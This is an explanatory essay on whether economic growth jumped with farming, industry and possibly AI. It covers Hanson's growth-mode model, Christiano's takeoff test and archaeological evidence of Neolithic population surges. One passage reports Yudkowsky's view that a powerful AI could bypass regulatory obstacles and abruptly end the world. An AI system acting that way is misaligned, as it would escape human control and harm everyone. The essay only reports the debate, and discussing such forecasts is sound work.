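# Did new technologies make economic growth jump? Evidence from farming to AI

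## What would count as a jump in growth

Economic growth is the rise in the amount an economy produces, and its speed has changed enormously over human history. According to De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), world output did not quite double between the year 1 and the year 1000. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy.

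The growth rate rose, but economists and historians disagree about whether it rose in a few jumps, as people took up farming and later industry, or gradually over thousands of years. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to raise the growth rate again, and they look to farming and industry for evidence of how fast it can rise.

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is how long output takes to double if that rate holds, and for low rates it is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage. Growth of 3% a year means a doubling in about 23 years, and growth of 0.1% means a doubling in 700. (The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), with g the growth rate as a fraction. The shortcut fails at high rates: an economy growing 100% a year doubles in one year, not in 0.7.)

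Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It was about $118 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank figures in the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). That was 6% more than in 2024, but the comparison is in current dollars, so it includes changes in prices and exchange rates, which growth figures normally exclude. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At those rates, output would double in 21 to 23 years.

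Output can grow because there are more workers, machines and fields, or because people get more out of the ones they have. Total factor productivity, the usual measure of technology, tracks the second source. It is output per unit of combined labour, capital and land. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. Suppose output grows 3% a year, labour 1% and capital 3%, and labour earns 60% of all income and capital 40%. The inputs then account for 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 percentage points of growth, and productivity for the remaining 1.2. That remainder also includes anything statisticians fail to measure.

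### Why population stands in for output

Nobody kept accounts of world output in 3000 BC, so scholars rely on rough population estimates. For most of history these serve fairly well, because the world had a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who described the mechanism around 1800. In such an economy, a better plough gives each family more food, so more children survive and the population grows. Each family then has less land, and food per person falls back to where it began, so the extra output ends up supporting a larger population. In the course notes *WEEK 2*, DeLong (2026) describes the whole span from about 5000 BC to 1500 as a period when better technology increased the population but did not improve people's lives.

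By De Long's figures, population rose more than a hundredfold between 10,000 BC and 1500, from 4 million to 425 million, while income per person rose by only about half. Between 1800 and 2000, population rose sevenfold and income per person more than eightfold. Measuring growth by population alone therefore leaves out much of the growth from about 1800 onward.

Population growth can also be used to estimate how fast technology improved under Malthusian conditions. Suppose the amount of land is fixed and landowners receive a third of all income. For income per person to stay level while the population grows, productivity must grow a third as fast as the population. Population growth of 0.06% a year would then imply that technology improved by 0.02% a year.

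The weakness in all this is the raw data. De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he used that relation to guess incomes before 1820. His early output series therefore uses the population data twice and cannot serve as an independent check on them. Roodman gets his starting figure, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC, simply by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. The technical paper behind that study, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), adopts error margins for population of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

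The published population series agree with one another quite well, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Newberry's survey of these datasets, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found that most authors adjust older estimates, which themselves adjust older ones. One widely used atlas bases its figures for the time before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

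### Levels and growth rates

A new technology can cause a jump in level or a jump in growth. A jump in level is a one-time rise in output or population, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. In a jump in growth, the growth rate itself rises quickly and stays higher. The growth rate can also rise gradually, with no particular moment of change.

Suppose three imaginary economies each start with output of 100 and growth of 0.1% a year. In the first, a new crop doubles output over the century after year 1000, and growth then returns to 0.1%. In the second, growth rises to 0.5% in year 1000 and stays there. In the third, growth rises evenly from 0.1% in year 0 to 0.5% in year 2000.

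| | Jump in level | Jump in growth | Gradual rise in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in year 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output in year 1000 | 270 | 270 | 740 |
| Output in year 1100 | 540 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Output in year 2000 | 1,300 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Growth rate in year 2000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

During its century of change, the economy with the new crop grows at about 0.7% a year, faster than either of the others ever does. An observer who saw only that century would identify it as the great break in history, but would misjudge the outcome nine hundred years later by a factor of thirty. We can distinguish a jump in level from a jump in growth only if we know how fast the economy grew afterwards.

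The other two columns are harder to tell apart. They start and end at the same values but differ in between, with 270 in one and 740 in the other in year 1000. Suppose a historian estimates output in that year at 450, with the 75% margin that Roodman adopts for the year 1. The true figure could then be anywhere from about 110 to 790, so the estimate is consistent with both histories.

### Sudden compared with what?

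Even a change that takes 2,000 years can count as a jump, depending on how fast the economy was growing before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) estimates that the output of foragers, people who lived by hunting and gathering, doubled about once every 224,000 years. At that rate, output grows by roughly 0.6% in 2,000 years. If the growth rate rises many times over within that period, the old way of living contributes almost nothing to the change, and the bend looks sharp on a graph of output.

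A rise in the growth rate should therefore count as a jump if it is complete in a short time compared with the economy's doubling time before the change. For Hanson's foragers, 2,000 years is less than 1% of a doubling time. For today's world economy, the same fraction is between two and three months, and in 2,000 years the economy would double more than eighty times.

The foragers' doubling time is an imperfect yardstick for two reasons. First, it is very uncertain. De Long's figures for 25,000 to 10,000 BC imply something nearer 60,000 years, though this matters little here because 2,000 years is still only about 3% of that. Second, and more seriously, an average over hundreds of thousands of years can hide large swings. Newberry notes that forager populations almost certainly rose and fell, with little or no sustained growth. If they sometimes grew quickly for a thousand years and then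 collapsed, a burst of growth at the start of farming would be less new than the average suggests, and what was new would be that the growth lasted.

### A test for AI

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which advanced AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. They long argued about whether takeoff would be fast or slow without agreeing on what those words meant. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that, like the yardstick above, compares each doubling of output with earlier ones. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

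Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, about six times the present rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience. The test depends on how much output grows in the years before it first doubles in a single year. If growth went from 3% to 20%, stayed there for four years and then reached 100%, output would double during those four years, so the takeoff would count as slow. If growth in successive years were 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and then 100%, output would rise by only 43% in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast.

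The test works for any number of years, so it can be applied to the past by looking for periods in which output doubled without first having doubled in a period four times as long. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, applies it to estimates that come mostly from De Long and finds two cases, neither of which is the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, most likely without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the records for that period are sparse.

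The case of 4000 BC is a close call. On De Long's figures, output grew by a factor of 1.8 over the preceding 4,000 years. If output in 4000 BC had been about an eighth higher, it would have doubled over that period and the exception would disappear. The margin of error that far back is many times larger than an eighth. AI Impacts also considered the three centuries after 1300, when output doubled after a long stretch without a doubling. Part of that growth was recovery, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300. AI Impacts left the episode off the list because output had also doubled earlier, in the 1,200 years up to 1200.

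The test has drawn a different kind of objection as a forecast about AI. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somewhat weaker AI will transform the economy before very powerful AI arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher on AI risk, disputed this in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker systems from moving world output much, so output will stay on its trend until an AI powerful enough to bypass those obstacles abruptly ends the world. Growth figures would then give no warning. The history of farming or steam can't settle this disagreement because it is about what AI will be able to do.

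A post titled *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that, even without a catastrophe, AI might improve gradually and still count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because its part of the economy stays small until late. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and AI's output quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total output grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. In the four years before that last one, it rises by only about 79%, short of the doubling the test requires for a slow takeoff, although AI's output grew at a constant rate throughout. The result depends on that rate. If AI's output only doubled each year, total output would double over four years well before it could double in one.

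### The competing readings

Scholars have drawn different histories from the same sparse data. Hanson divides the past into growth modes, ways of producing such as foraging, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer, and Roodman after him, see a steady acceleration, in which a larger world produces more new ideas and so grows faster. The economist Oded Galor's theory has a single transition, from Malthusian stagnation to sustained growth at the Industrial Revolution.

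People disagree partly because they measure different things. Newberry puts typical population growth at about 0% a year for foragers, 0.1% for farmers and 1% since industrialisation, and so finds two transitions in population. Newberry finds only the industrial transition in income per person. Both findings can be true, because in a Malthusian economy farming would increase the population without changing income per person.

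The choice between modes and acceleration may matter less for AI than the intensity of the debate suggests. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on what the dispute means for forecasts, argues that another large rise in growth is possible this century on either reading, although the case is somewhat weaker if growth came in separate modes. The case would be much weaker if the past held only a one-off transition.

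We may also be unable to tell from the historical record whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few distinct jumps. Ben Garfinkel, who re-examined Kremer's evidence, considers the population estimates for early periods too unreliable to distinguish the two.

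## How output from an old and a new way of producing adds up

A new way of producing usually starts small, so even if it grows fast, it adds little to total growth at first. How quickly it changes the total depends on its growth rate and on whether it competes with the old way or helps it. Hanson fitted a fairly simple model of this to two million years of estimated output.

### Food found and food made

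Christiano gave the simplest example in the online discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). A society's total food is the food it finds plus the food it makes. Suppose people find 100 units every year. They make 1 unit in the first year, and the amount they make grows by 0.1% a year.

| Year | Food found | Food made | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
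| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.001% |
| 2,300 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 0.009% |
| 4,600 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.05% |
| 6,900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.09% |
| 9,200 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 0.1% |

Total growth climbs from almost nothing to almost 0.1% a year, though neither part ever speeds up, because a growing share of the food comes from the part that grows. Most of the change happens while food made goes from 10% to 90% of the total, which takes about 4,400 years. This is a jump compared with the old doubling time, since total food would have needed 70,000 years to double at its year 0 growth rate.

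Christiano thinks the real break would have been blurrier, because the amount of food people found varied at random and better tools probably helped with finding food as well as producing it. Still, this is the only transition for which Christiano sees a reason, before looking at the data, to expect a jump. The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. If a small population grows much faster than the rest of the world, world growth speeds up once that population makes up a large part of the total.

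### The general formula

Call the old part's output x and its growth rate g, and the new part's output y and its growth rate h. Hanson combines them with a standard formula from economics, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) combination:

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number a, the CES power, describes how well the two parts replace each other. When a is 1, the formula is the plain sum x + y, as in the food example. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate of the total:

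growth of Y = (1 − s) × g + s × h, where s = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

Total growth is therefore always a weighted average of the two parts' growth rates, with weight s on the new part. If we price each part at what one more unit of it would add to the total, s is also the new part's share of total value.

The ratio of the two weights, s / (1 − s), equals (y/x)^a, so it grows at a steady rate of a × (h − g). The weight itself then follows an S-curve, slow at first, fastest at one half and slow again near the end. For the weight to go from 10% to 90%, the ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so the transition takes

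4.4 / (a × (h − g)) years.

In the food example a is 1 and the gap in growth rates is 0.001, which gives the 4,400 years. If the old part hardly grows, the new part doubles about 6.3/a times during the transition, however fast it grows. Faster growth shortens the transition because each doubling takes fewer years.

| CES power | Total from 100 units of each part | Doublings of the new part during the transition |
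|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 133 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 200 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 13 |
| 0.094 | 160,000 | 67 |

### Rivals and complements

With a power above 1, the two parts are substitutes, and the total is smaller than their plain sum. This reasonably describes two ways of life that compete for the same land and labour, since people can't hunt in a field cleared for wheat. At a power of 2.4, adding 10 units of the new part to 100 of the old raises the total by less than 0.2. The new part hardly affects the total until it is nearly as large as the old one, and then it quickly comes to dominate. Textbook versions of the formula usually keep the power at 1 or below, because above 1 a mixture yields less than either part alone would with all the resources. At 2.4, for example, 50 units of each give a total of only 67, while 100 units of either alone give 100.

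Below 1 the parts are complements: each is worth more when there is more of the other. If the power is still above 0, the new part takes over in the end, but slowly. (Many economists put the border between substitutes and complements at 0 instead, because below 0 the faster-growing part no longer takes over at all.)

As the power a approaches 0, both weights approach one half, whatever the size of the parts, so total growth approaches the average of the two growth rates. Hanson mistakenly writes that at exactly 0 the formula becomes x times y, which would make the two rates add up. If the parts grow at 1% and 3%, the total grows at 2% in this limit, while their product would grow at 4%. Hanson is right that the transition takes forever at 0, and the mistake doesn't affect the fit, since neither of the powers in it is 0.

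Below 0, the slower part holds back the total. The effect is easiest to see if we give each part an explicit weight of one half and set a to −1:

Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

Suppose x is a grain harvest fixed at 100, and y is the capacity to mill it, also 100 at the start. The total is then 100. Doubling the milling capacity raises the total to 133, and raising capacity tenfold brings it to 182. With a hundred times the original capacity the total is 198, and however much capacity grows, the total cannot exceed 200, twice its starting level.

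Milling's share of total value meanwhile falls from 50% to 33%, then to 9% and 1%. An economist looking at prices would see milling, the fastest-growing activity, become cheap while total growth fell back towards the growth rate of the harvest.

The cap depends on w, the fast part's initial share of value. Even if that part grows without limit, it can multiply the total by at most (1 − w)^(1/a). When a is −1, a fast part that starts with a 5% share can raise the total by at most about 5%, and one that starts with a 90% share can raise it at most tenfold.

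### Hanson's fit

The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper on growth modes applies the formula to 54 estimates of world output, most of them from De Long's series. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two population estimates based on newer research: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

Hanson combined foraging with farming, then combined the result with industry. He chose the growth rates, starting levels and CES powers that best fit the data. The first three rows below are his estimates, and the rest follow from the formula.

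| | Foraging | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 224,000 years | 909 years | 6.3 years |
| Date when it outweighs the older modes | – | 4856 BC | 2020 |
| CES power | – | 2.4 | 0.094 |
| Length of transition (weight from 10% to 90%) | – | 2,400 years | 430 years |
| The same, in doublings of the new mode | – | 2.7 | 68 |
| The same, as a share of the old mode's doubling time | – | 1% | 47% |

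The industrial transition is much shorter in years but far more gradual by the other two measures. Farming went from minor to dominant within about 1% of a forager doubling time, which is a clear jump. Industry takes almost half of a farming doubling time, and on these numbers its weight will not reach 90% until the 2230s. If both powers had been 1, the farming transition would have taken 5,800 years and the industrial one 40.

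Hanson explains the two powers by how the modes affected each other. Farmers and foragers competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial techniques spread to farms.

But the second explanation fits poorly with the date of 2020. Farms stopped producing most of the world's output long before then, so the "old" mode must include much of what we normally call industry. Hanson therefore looked for activities that were already growing at about the new speed when the world economy was still growing slowly, and found some in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The new mode might then be a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists, though Hanson calls the evidence for this weak.

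The power may also be low because industry reached different countries at different times. A staggered series of quick transitions would look like one slow transition in the world total. Garfinkel similarly argues that new methods spread so messily that there is no reason to expect world output during a transition to follow a neat combination of two exponential curves. The figure of 0.094 may partly reflect how slowly industry spread, which would make it a weaker measure of how much industry depended on the old economy.

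The power for farming is no more certain. De Long's series has only two dates, 5000 and 4000 BC, within that 2,400-year transition. Hanson later proposed, in the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, that growth instead accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, citing early signs of settled life in the archaeological record. If growth went from 10% to 90% of the way over that span, the power for farming would be about 0.06. Farming would then have complemented foraging even more strongly than industry complemented farming, and there would be no clear jump in growth.

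### A doubling every two weeks

Hanson then asks how fast a further growth mode would be if it resembled the earlier ones. In the fit, output doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson adds a third, more speculative comparison, between foraging and the earlier growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these three ratios gives a next doubling time that would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

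To estimate when the next mode of growth will arrive, Hanson assumes that industry will last for about as many doublings of world output as an earlier mode did. Based on foraging and farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, while based on brain growth it would arrive in 2072. Another way of counting doublings gives dates between 2067 and 2120. In an illustration that starts in 2041, the economy grows by a larger factor within six years than it did in the two million years before.

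The closeness of the three doubling times makes the forecast look more precise than it is, because the forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula. When Hanson fitted the same data with a plain sum of four exponential curves, the next doubling time ranged from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), in which Hanson first announced the idea, gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper says only that the evidence "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days.

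A second difficulty is that the forecast starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 11% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. World output doubled in the 19 years up to 2019, about 48 times as fast as in Hanson's farming mode. If we take 19 years as the industrial doubling time and apply speed-ups of 48 and 250, output in the next mode would double in between four weeks and five months. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but it is up to ten times slower than the headline forecast.

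Hanson repeated the forecast for general readers in IEEE Spectrum. *Economics Of The Singularity* starts from a current doubling time of 15 years, assumes a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and predicts a new doubling time of a week to a month. Those inputs give about three weeks to three months. A current doubling time of around six years would fit the stated range much better.

### Checking the fit against growth since 1900

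Hanson tested the method by refitting both models using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold between 1900 and 2000, while the CES combination, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold growth. In De Long's series, output grew 37-fold. The CES prediction was too low mainly because it put the industrial crossover in about 2060, forty years later than the fit to all the data. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was nearly the same as in that fit. Hanson concludes that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

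The 35-fold prediction is impressive, but it depends partly on a choice De Long made in building the series. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and so, "somewhat arbitrarily", multiplied the growth of income per person since 1800 by four. The adjustment doubles measured growth in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so it affects the data behind the prediction and the data that test it in the same way. Without the adjustment, output grew about 19-fold in the twentieth century. Hanson had also seen the whole series before deciding how many curves to use.

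Growth since 2000 is a fairer test, because Hanson could not have known it. In the table below, the middle column follows from the published CES fit. The estimates on the right are from De Long's series, except for the last row, which uses the doubling that Roodman reports. All rates compound continuously. (As an ordinary yearly percentage, the final figure would be 3.7%.)

| Period | Yearly growth in the CES fit | Estimated yearly growth |
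|---|---|---|
| 1650–1750 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1750–1850 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1850–1950 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| 2000–2019 | 5.2% | 3.6% |

The fitted curve matches output closely for three and a half centuries. Then actual growth slowed, while the curve kept accelerating. By 2020, when the two growth rates of 0.1% and 11% have equal weight, the curve grows about 5.5% a year. It rises 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, while actual output doubled. De Long's allowance for new goods would add about 0.7 percentage points to the actual growth rate, which closes less than half of the gap. The sum of four exponentials also overshoots, but by less, rising 2.4-fold.

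Hanson also fitted the main rival to his CES model, a simple hyperbolic curve in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. It did worse, reaching infinity in 2004. Roodman's more careful version of hyperbolic growth, which allows for random shocks, also overestimates growth since 1990. The recent slowdown is a problem for both the CES model and hyperbolic growth, but it would be less of a problem for a model in which industrial growth had settled at a steady 3% or 4%.

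The middle column of the table also shows that a model made of separate growth modes need not contain a visible jump. With a power as low as 0.094, growth rises gradually for centuries, and the years from 1650 to 2000 viewed alone would look like a steady acceleration. We therefore cannot tell from a smooth rise in the industrial-era data whether there was one process or two.

### Can a few curves describe history?

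Critics also question how much the good fit to the past shows. Hanson's CES model has eight adjustable parameters: a starting level and a growth rate for each of three modes, and two CES powers. Roodman's model has four. In the discussion with Garfinkel, Christiano argues that a model with twice as many parameters should fit much better even if it is wrong. Christiano had fitted curves to artificial histories in which growth accelerated continuously with random ups and downs, and found that two unrelated exponential curves joined together often matched these well too.

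In Hanson's figures, separate modes fit better than the simple hyperbolic curve, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. But Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects that Hanson never specifies what kind of errors the model allows. Any curve fits any data if we can attribute every gap to error. A proper test would, for example, assume that the errors are independent and check whether they are. Hanson's probably aren't, since his paper mentions leftover fluctuations that last 500 to 1,500 years. Roodman still finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, but he wants a simple theory that would produce them.

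Garfinkel's case for separate modes relies more on how people lived than on growth curves. Human evolution may have driven most of the growth among foragers. Farmers grew in number by clearing land, spreading better crops and accumulating draught animals, which are forms of capital that people who moved from camp to camp could not build up. Industrial economies differed in their energy sources, schooling, institutions and organised research. Christiano replies that a long list of differences makes a jump less likely unless something made them all change together, because growth would have risen gradually if they had changed at different times. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries and influenced one another, but admits the explanations for this are not very satisfying. He rates separate modes and noisy acceleration as about equally plausible.

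Roodman's technical paper raises a more basic problem. Hanson's curves have no starting date, so the model implies that farming and industry already existed two million years ago among our ape-like ancestors, in amounts too small to notice. Taken literally, this is absurd, because industry that doubles every 6.3 years would have doubled more than 300,000 times since then. Its original size would be its present size divided by a number with about 96,000 digits.

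Hanson's paper suggests that a growth mode may need a minimum scale, so people could not have started it until the economy reached a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may give people more chances to discover the mode. With either explanation, the model no longer implies that factories existed in prehistory. The fit barely changes, because the new mode's implied output before its start was far too small to matter. But the date of the next mode becomes harder to predict. Counting past doublings helps only if the thresholds are separated by about the same number of doublings, and nobody knows where the next threshold is. The second explanation also brings Hanson closer to Kremer's theory of steady acceleration.

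The two views also agree if Hanson's pattern continues beyond the next mode. Suppose each mode lasts for about ten doublings and grows a hundred times faster than the one before. If the first of them lasts twenty weeks, the second lasts a day and a half and the third about twenty minutes. Roodman points out that these durations add up to a finite time, so output reaches infinity at a definite date, as in hyperbolic growth. Hanson doesn't reach this conclusion because he expects physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of the next transition.

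*A note on historical economic growth* accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but concedes there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. The pattern is based on two transitions, or three if brain growth counts, and the ratios between their growth rates depend on rough early data.

A mode may not even have a steady growth rate. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by similar amounts each year, rather than by similar percentages. Productivity that starts at 100 and gains 1 point a year grows by 1% at first, but by only 0.5% once it reaches 200. If this holds in general, the growth rate within a mode would tend to fall unless something else, such as a growing workforce, made up for it.

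Hanson's model also suggests that, before a transition, the new mode should already exist on a small scale and be growing at roughly the speed that the whole economy will later reach. But small parts of the economy often grow fast, and Hanson notes that this growth usually ends because the size of the whole economy limits it. To speed up the whole economy, the new mode would have to keep up its pace after becoming large.

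## The shift to farming

Farming is the sharpest jump in Hanson's fit, but the data include only two dates within the transition. Archaeologists have much more evidence from individual regions. Regional populations often surged when farming arrived, yet over several thousand years early farming populations seem to have grown no faster than some foraging populations.

Farming became practical after the last Ice Age, when the climate turned warmer, wetter and much steadier about 11,700 years ago. Farming then began independently in about a dozen places, according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*. It spread from the Near East across Europe over some 4,000 years. It reached central Europe about 7,500 years ago, and Britain, Ireland and southern Scandinavia about 6,000 years ago.

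Populations often came to specialise in crops slowly, as Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024) note in *A model of long-term population growth*. In the part of western Argentina they studied, people have taken up farming to varying degrees over the last 3,000 years. In northern Europe, the farming frontier stood still just south of Denmark for more than a thousand years from about 5200 BC, according to Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*. Foragers north of the frontier had regular contact with farmers long before farming spread further north.

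### Counting radiocarbon dates

Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bones and seeds, so archaeologists can estimate how a population changed by counting the remains from each period.

Researchers find the ages by radiocarbon dating. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and after they die, half of what remains decays about every 5,700 years. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert each measurement into a range of possible calendar years, some more likely than others. They then add up the probabilities for each year across all the dates from a region. If the total for one year is twice the total for another, the region probably had about twice as many people, as long as the amount of dated material per person stayed the same.

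Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Steady percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they fitted a line and took its slope as the growth rate.

Older remains have had more time to rot or wash away, which makes early populations look too small and growth too fast. Zahid and colleagues used a standard correction in which the number of surviving dates is proportional to (t + 2,176)^−1.39, where t is the age in years. This means something left behind 6,000 years ago is about 2.4 times as likely to have survived as something left 13,000 years ago. The correction lowers their estimate of population growth over that period from 0.053% to 0.041% a year.

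The calibration curve can also create false peaks. Zahid and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of dates from a smoothly growing population. The results varied most at about the same times as some spikes in the real data, such as one around 9,500 years ago, so those spikes are probably not real.

Archaeologists also choose what to date, and may take dozens of samples from a famous ceremonial site and none from an ordinary camp. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reduced this bias by sorting 8,023 dates into 4,090 phases of occupation, each no longer than 200 years, and counting each phase once.

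Changes in how people lived are harder to correct for. A farming village usually housed more people than a foragers' camp, but the count gives both the same weight. Downey and colleagues estimated from the sizes of settlements in recent societies and at archaeological sites that farming settlements had two to eight times as many people as foragers' camps. The population could therefore have grown several times over as people moved from camps to villages, without any rise in the number of dates. Foragers who moved often may also have left several camps a year, which would hide even more of the increase.

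### Young skeletons

Cemeteries provide a separate measure, which tracks births rather than population size. In a growing population each generation is larger than the one before, so young people make up a larger share of the living. They also make up a larger share of the dead, even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same. At growth of 1.5% a year, for example, 1.7 times as many people were born 10 years ago as 45 years ago.

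Researchers therefore look at the skeletons of people who died at age 5 or older and calculate the share who died before 20. They leave out younger children because cemeteries contain too few of them. Downey and colleagues collected data on 212 European cemeteries and kept the 101 that met their standards for dating, sample size and evidence of natural death. The median share was 16% in foragers' cemeteries and 27% in farmers'.

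Cemeteries are a small and uneven sample. Some of those in the study had only about ten skeletons, people may have used a single cemetery for centuries, and few forager cemeteries date from just before farming arrived. If foragers tended to bury their children elsewhere, or if a new disease killed more teenagers, the share would rise with farming even if births did not. As Zahid and colleagues point out, a population's growth rate also depends on its death rate, which the cemetery data do not show.

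Downey and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.86 between the radiocarbon and cemetery curves. This is weaker support than it seems, because both curves are smoothed and rise after farming arrives, and such curves nearly always correlate strongly. Their agreement is better evidence of when the surge happened than of how large it was.

### The surge

The French researcher Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel did much of the work that linked farming to a rise in births. This rise is known as the Neolithic demographic transition, after the period of the first farmers. Bocquet-Appel (2008) reported signs of it in Europe, North Africa and North America. The review *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes his comparison of 200 cemeteries, which suggested that births per woman in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, rose from 4.5 to 10.

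The usual explanation is that settled women walked less and ate more carbohydrates, so they had more energy to spare and could probably conceive again sooner after a birth.

Small changes in births have large effects on population growth. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, with the death rates of recent foragers, a population grows 0.04% a year at 4.11 births per woman and 0.08% at 4.15. The growth rate is roughly ln R / T, where R is the number of daughters per woman who survive to have children and T is the length of a generation. Their figures imply a generation of about 25 years. Two extra births per woman would then multiply R by about 1.5 and raise growth to about 1.6% a year.

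An increase from 4.5 to 10 births per woman would add more than 3 percentage points to annual population growth, enough to multiply a population about twentyfold every century. No early farming population could have sustained that growth for long. If the estimate for the Levant is roughly right, deaths must soon have risen almost as much as births.

Many models of the spread of farming assume that early farming populations grew by 1% to 3% a year, but much of the evidence for this is indirect. According to *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, earlier models took their rates from later pre-industrial farmers who had settled empty land. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues assumed natural growth of 1.5% to 3.5%, based on the archaeological literature. But they also cite one estimate, based on radiocarbon dates, that the population of rice farmers on the Japanese island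 of Kyushu grew by about 2% a year after about 715 BC.

Estimates for larger areas are much lower. Downey and colleagues lined up 24 European regions by the date when farming reached each one, and found that population grew by an average of 0.172% a year over the next 420 years, which roughly doubled it. At 1% a year, it would have doubled in 70 years. Such a short burst could easily be hidden in their average, because the regions' starting dates are uncertain and averaging spreads bursts out. In *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*, a higher-resolution study, regional growth rates are mostly below 0.5%.

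The climate may have contributed to some of these surges. *Climate induced human demographic and cultural change in northern Europe* estimates that the population around the Baltic grew 3.3-fold between 6,000 and 5,600 years ago, or about 0.3% a year. Farming was reaching southern Scandinavia at the time, but summers also warmed by 2 °C. But Downey and colleagues note that earlier work found little connection between climate and the booms and busts across Europe.

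### Collapse, or people moving on?

After the initial 420 years of growth, the populations that Downey and colleagues studied shrank for about 840 years, by 20% on average and considerably more in some places, including Britain. The researchers suggest that deaths caught up with births and then exceeded them.

Silva and Vander Linden (2017), in *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, offer a different explanation. They divided 14,535 radiocarbon dates from Europe and the Near East into eleven regions along the route by which farming spread. The booms came one after another along the route, and the population of one region tended to dip just as farmers moved into the next. In the southern Balkans, for example, the number of dates fell around 7,500 years ago, when farming began to spread across central Europe. On this view, the "bust" was mostly emigration, and the boom that followed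 in the next region added little to the total population.

Emigration is a less likely explanation for Britain and Ireland, because farmers moving west could go no further. Silva and Vander Linden suggest that failing agriculture, environmental change and changes in the kinds of sites people left behind may have affected the count there.

Independent evidence confirms that some later declines were real. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* describes a collapse and a change of population, and pollen from the area shows that forest grew back between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it would on abandoned fields. Similar regrowth occurred in Denmark and southern Sweden. But the Paris Basin collapse came more than two thousand years after farming reached the area, so it can't have been the end of the original boom.

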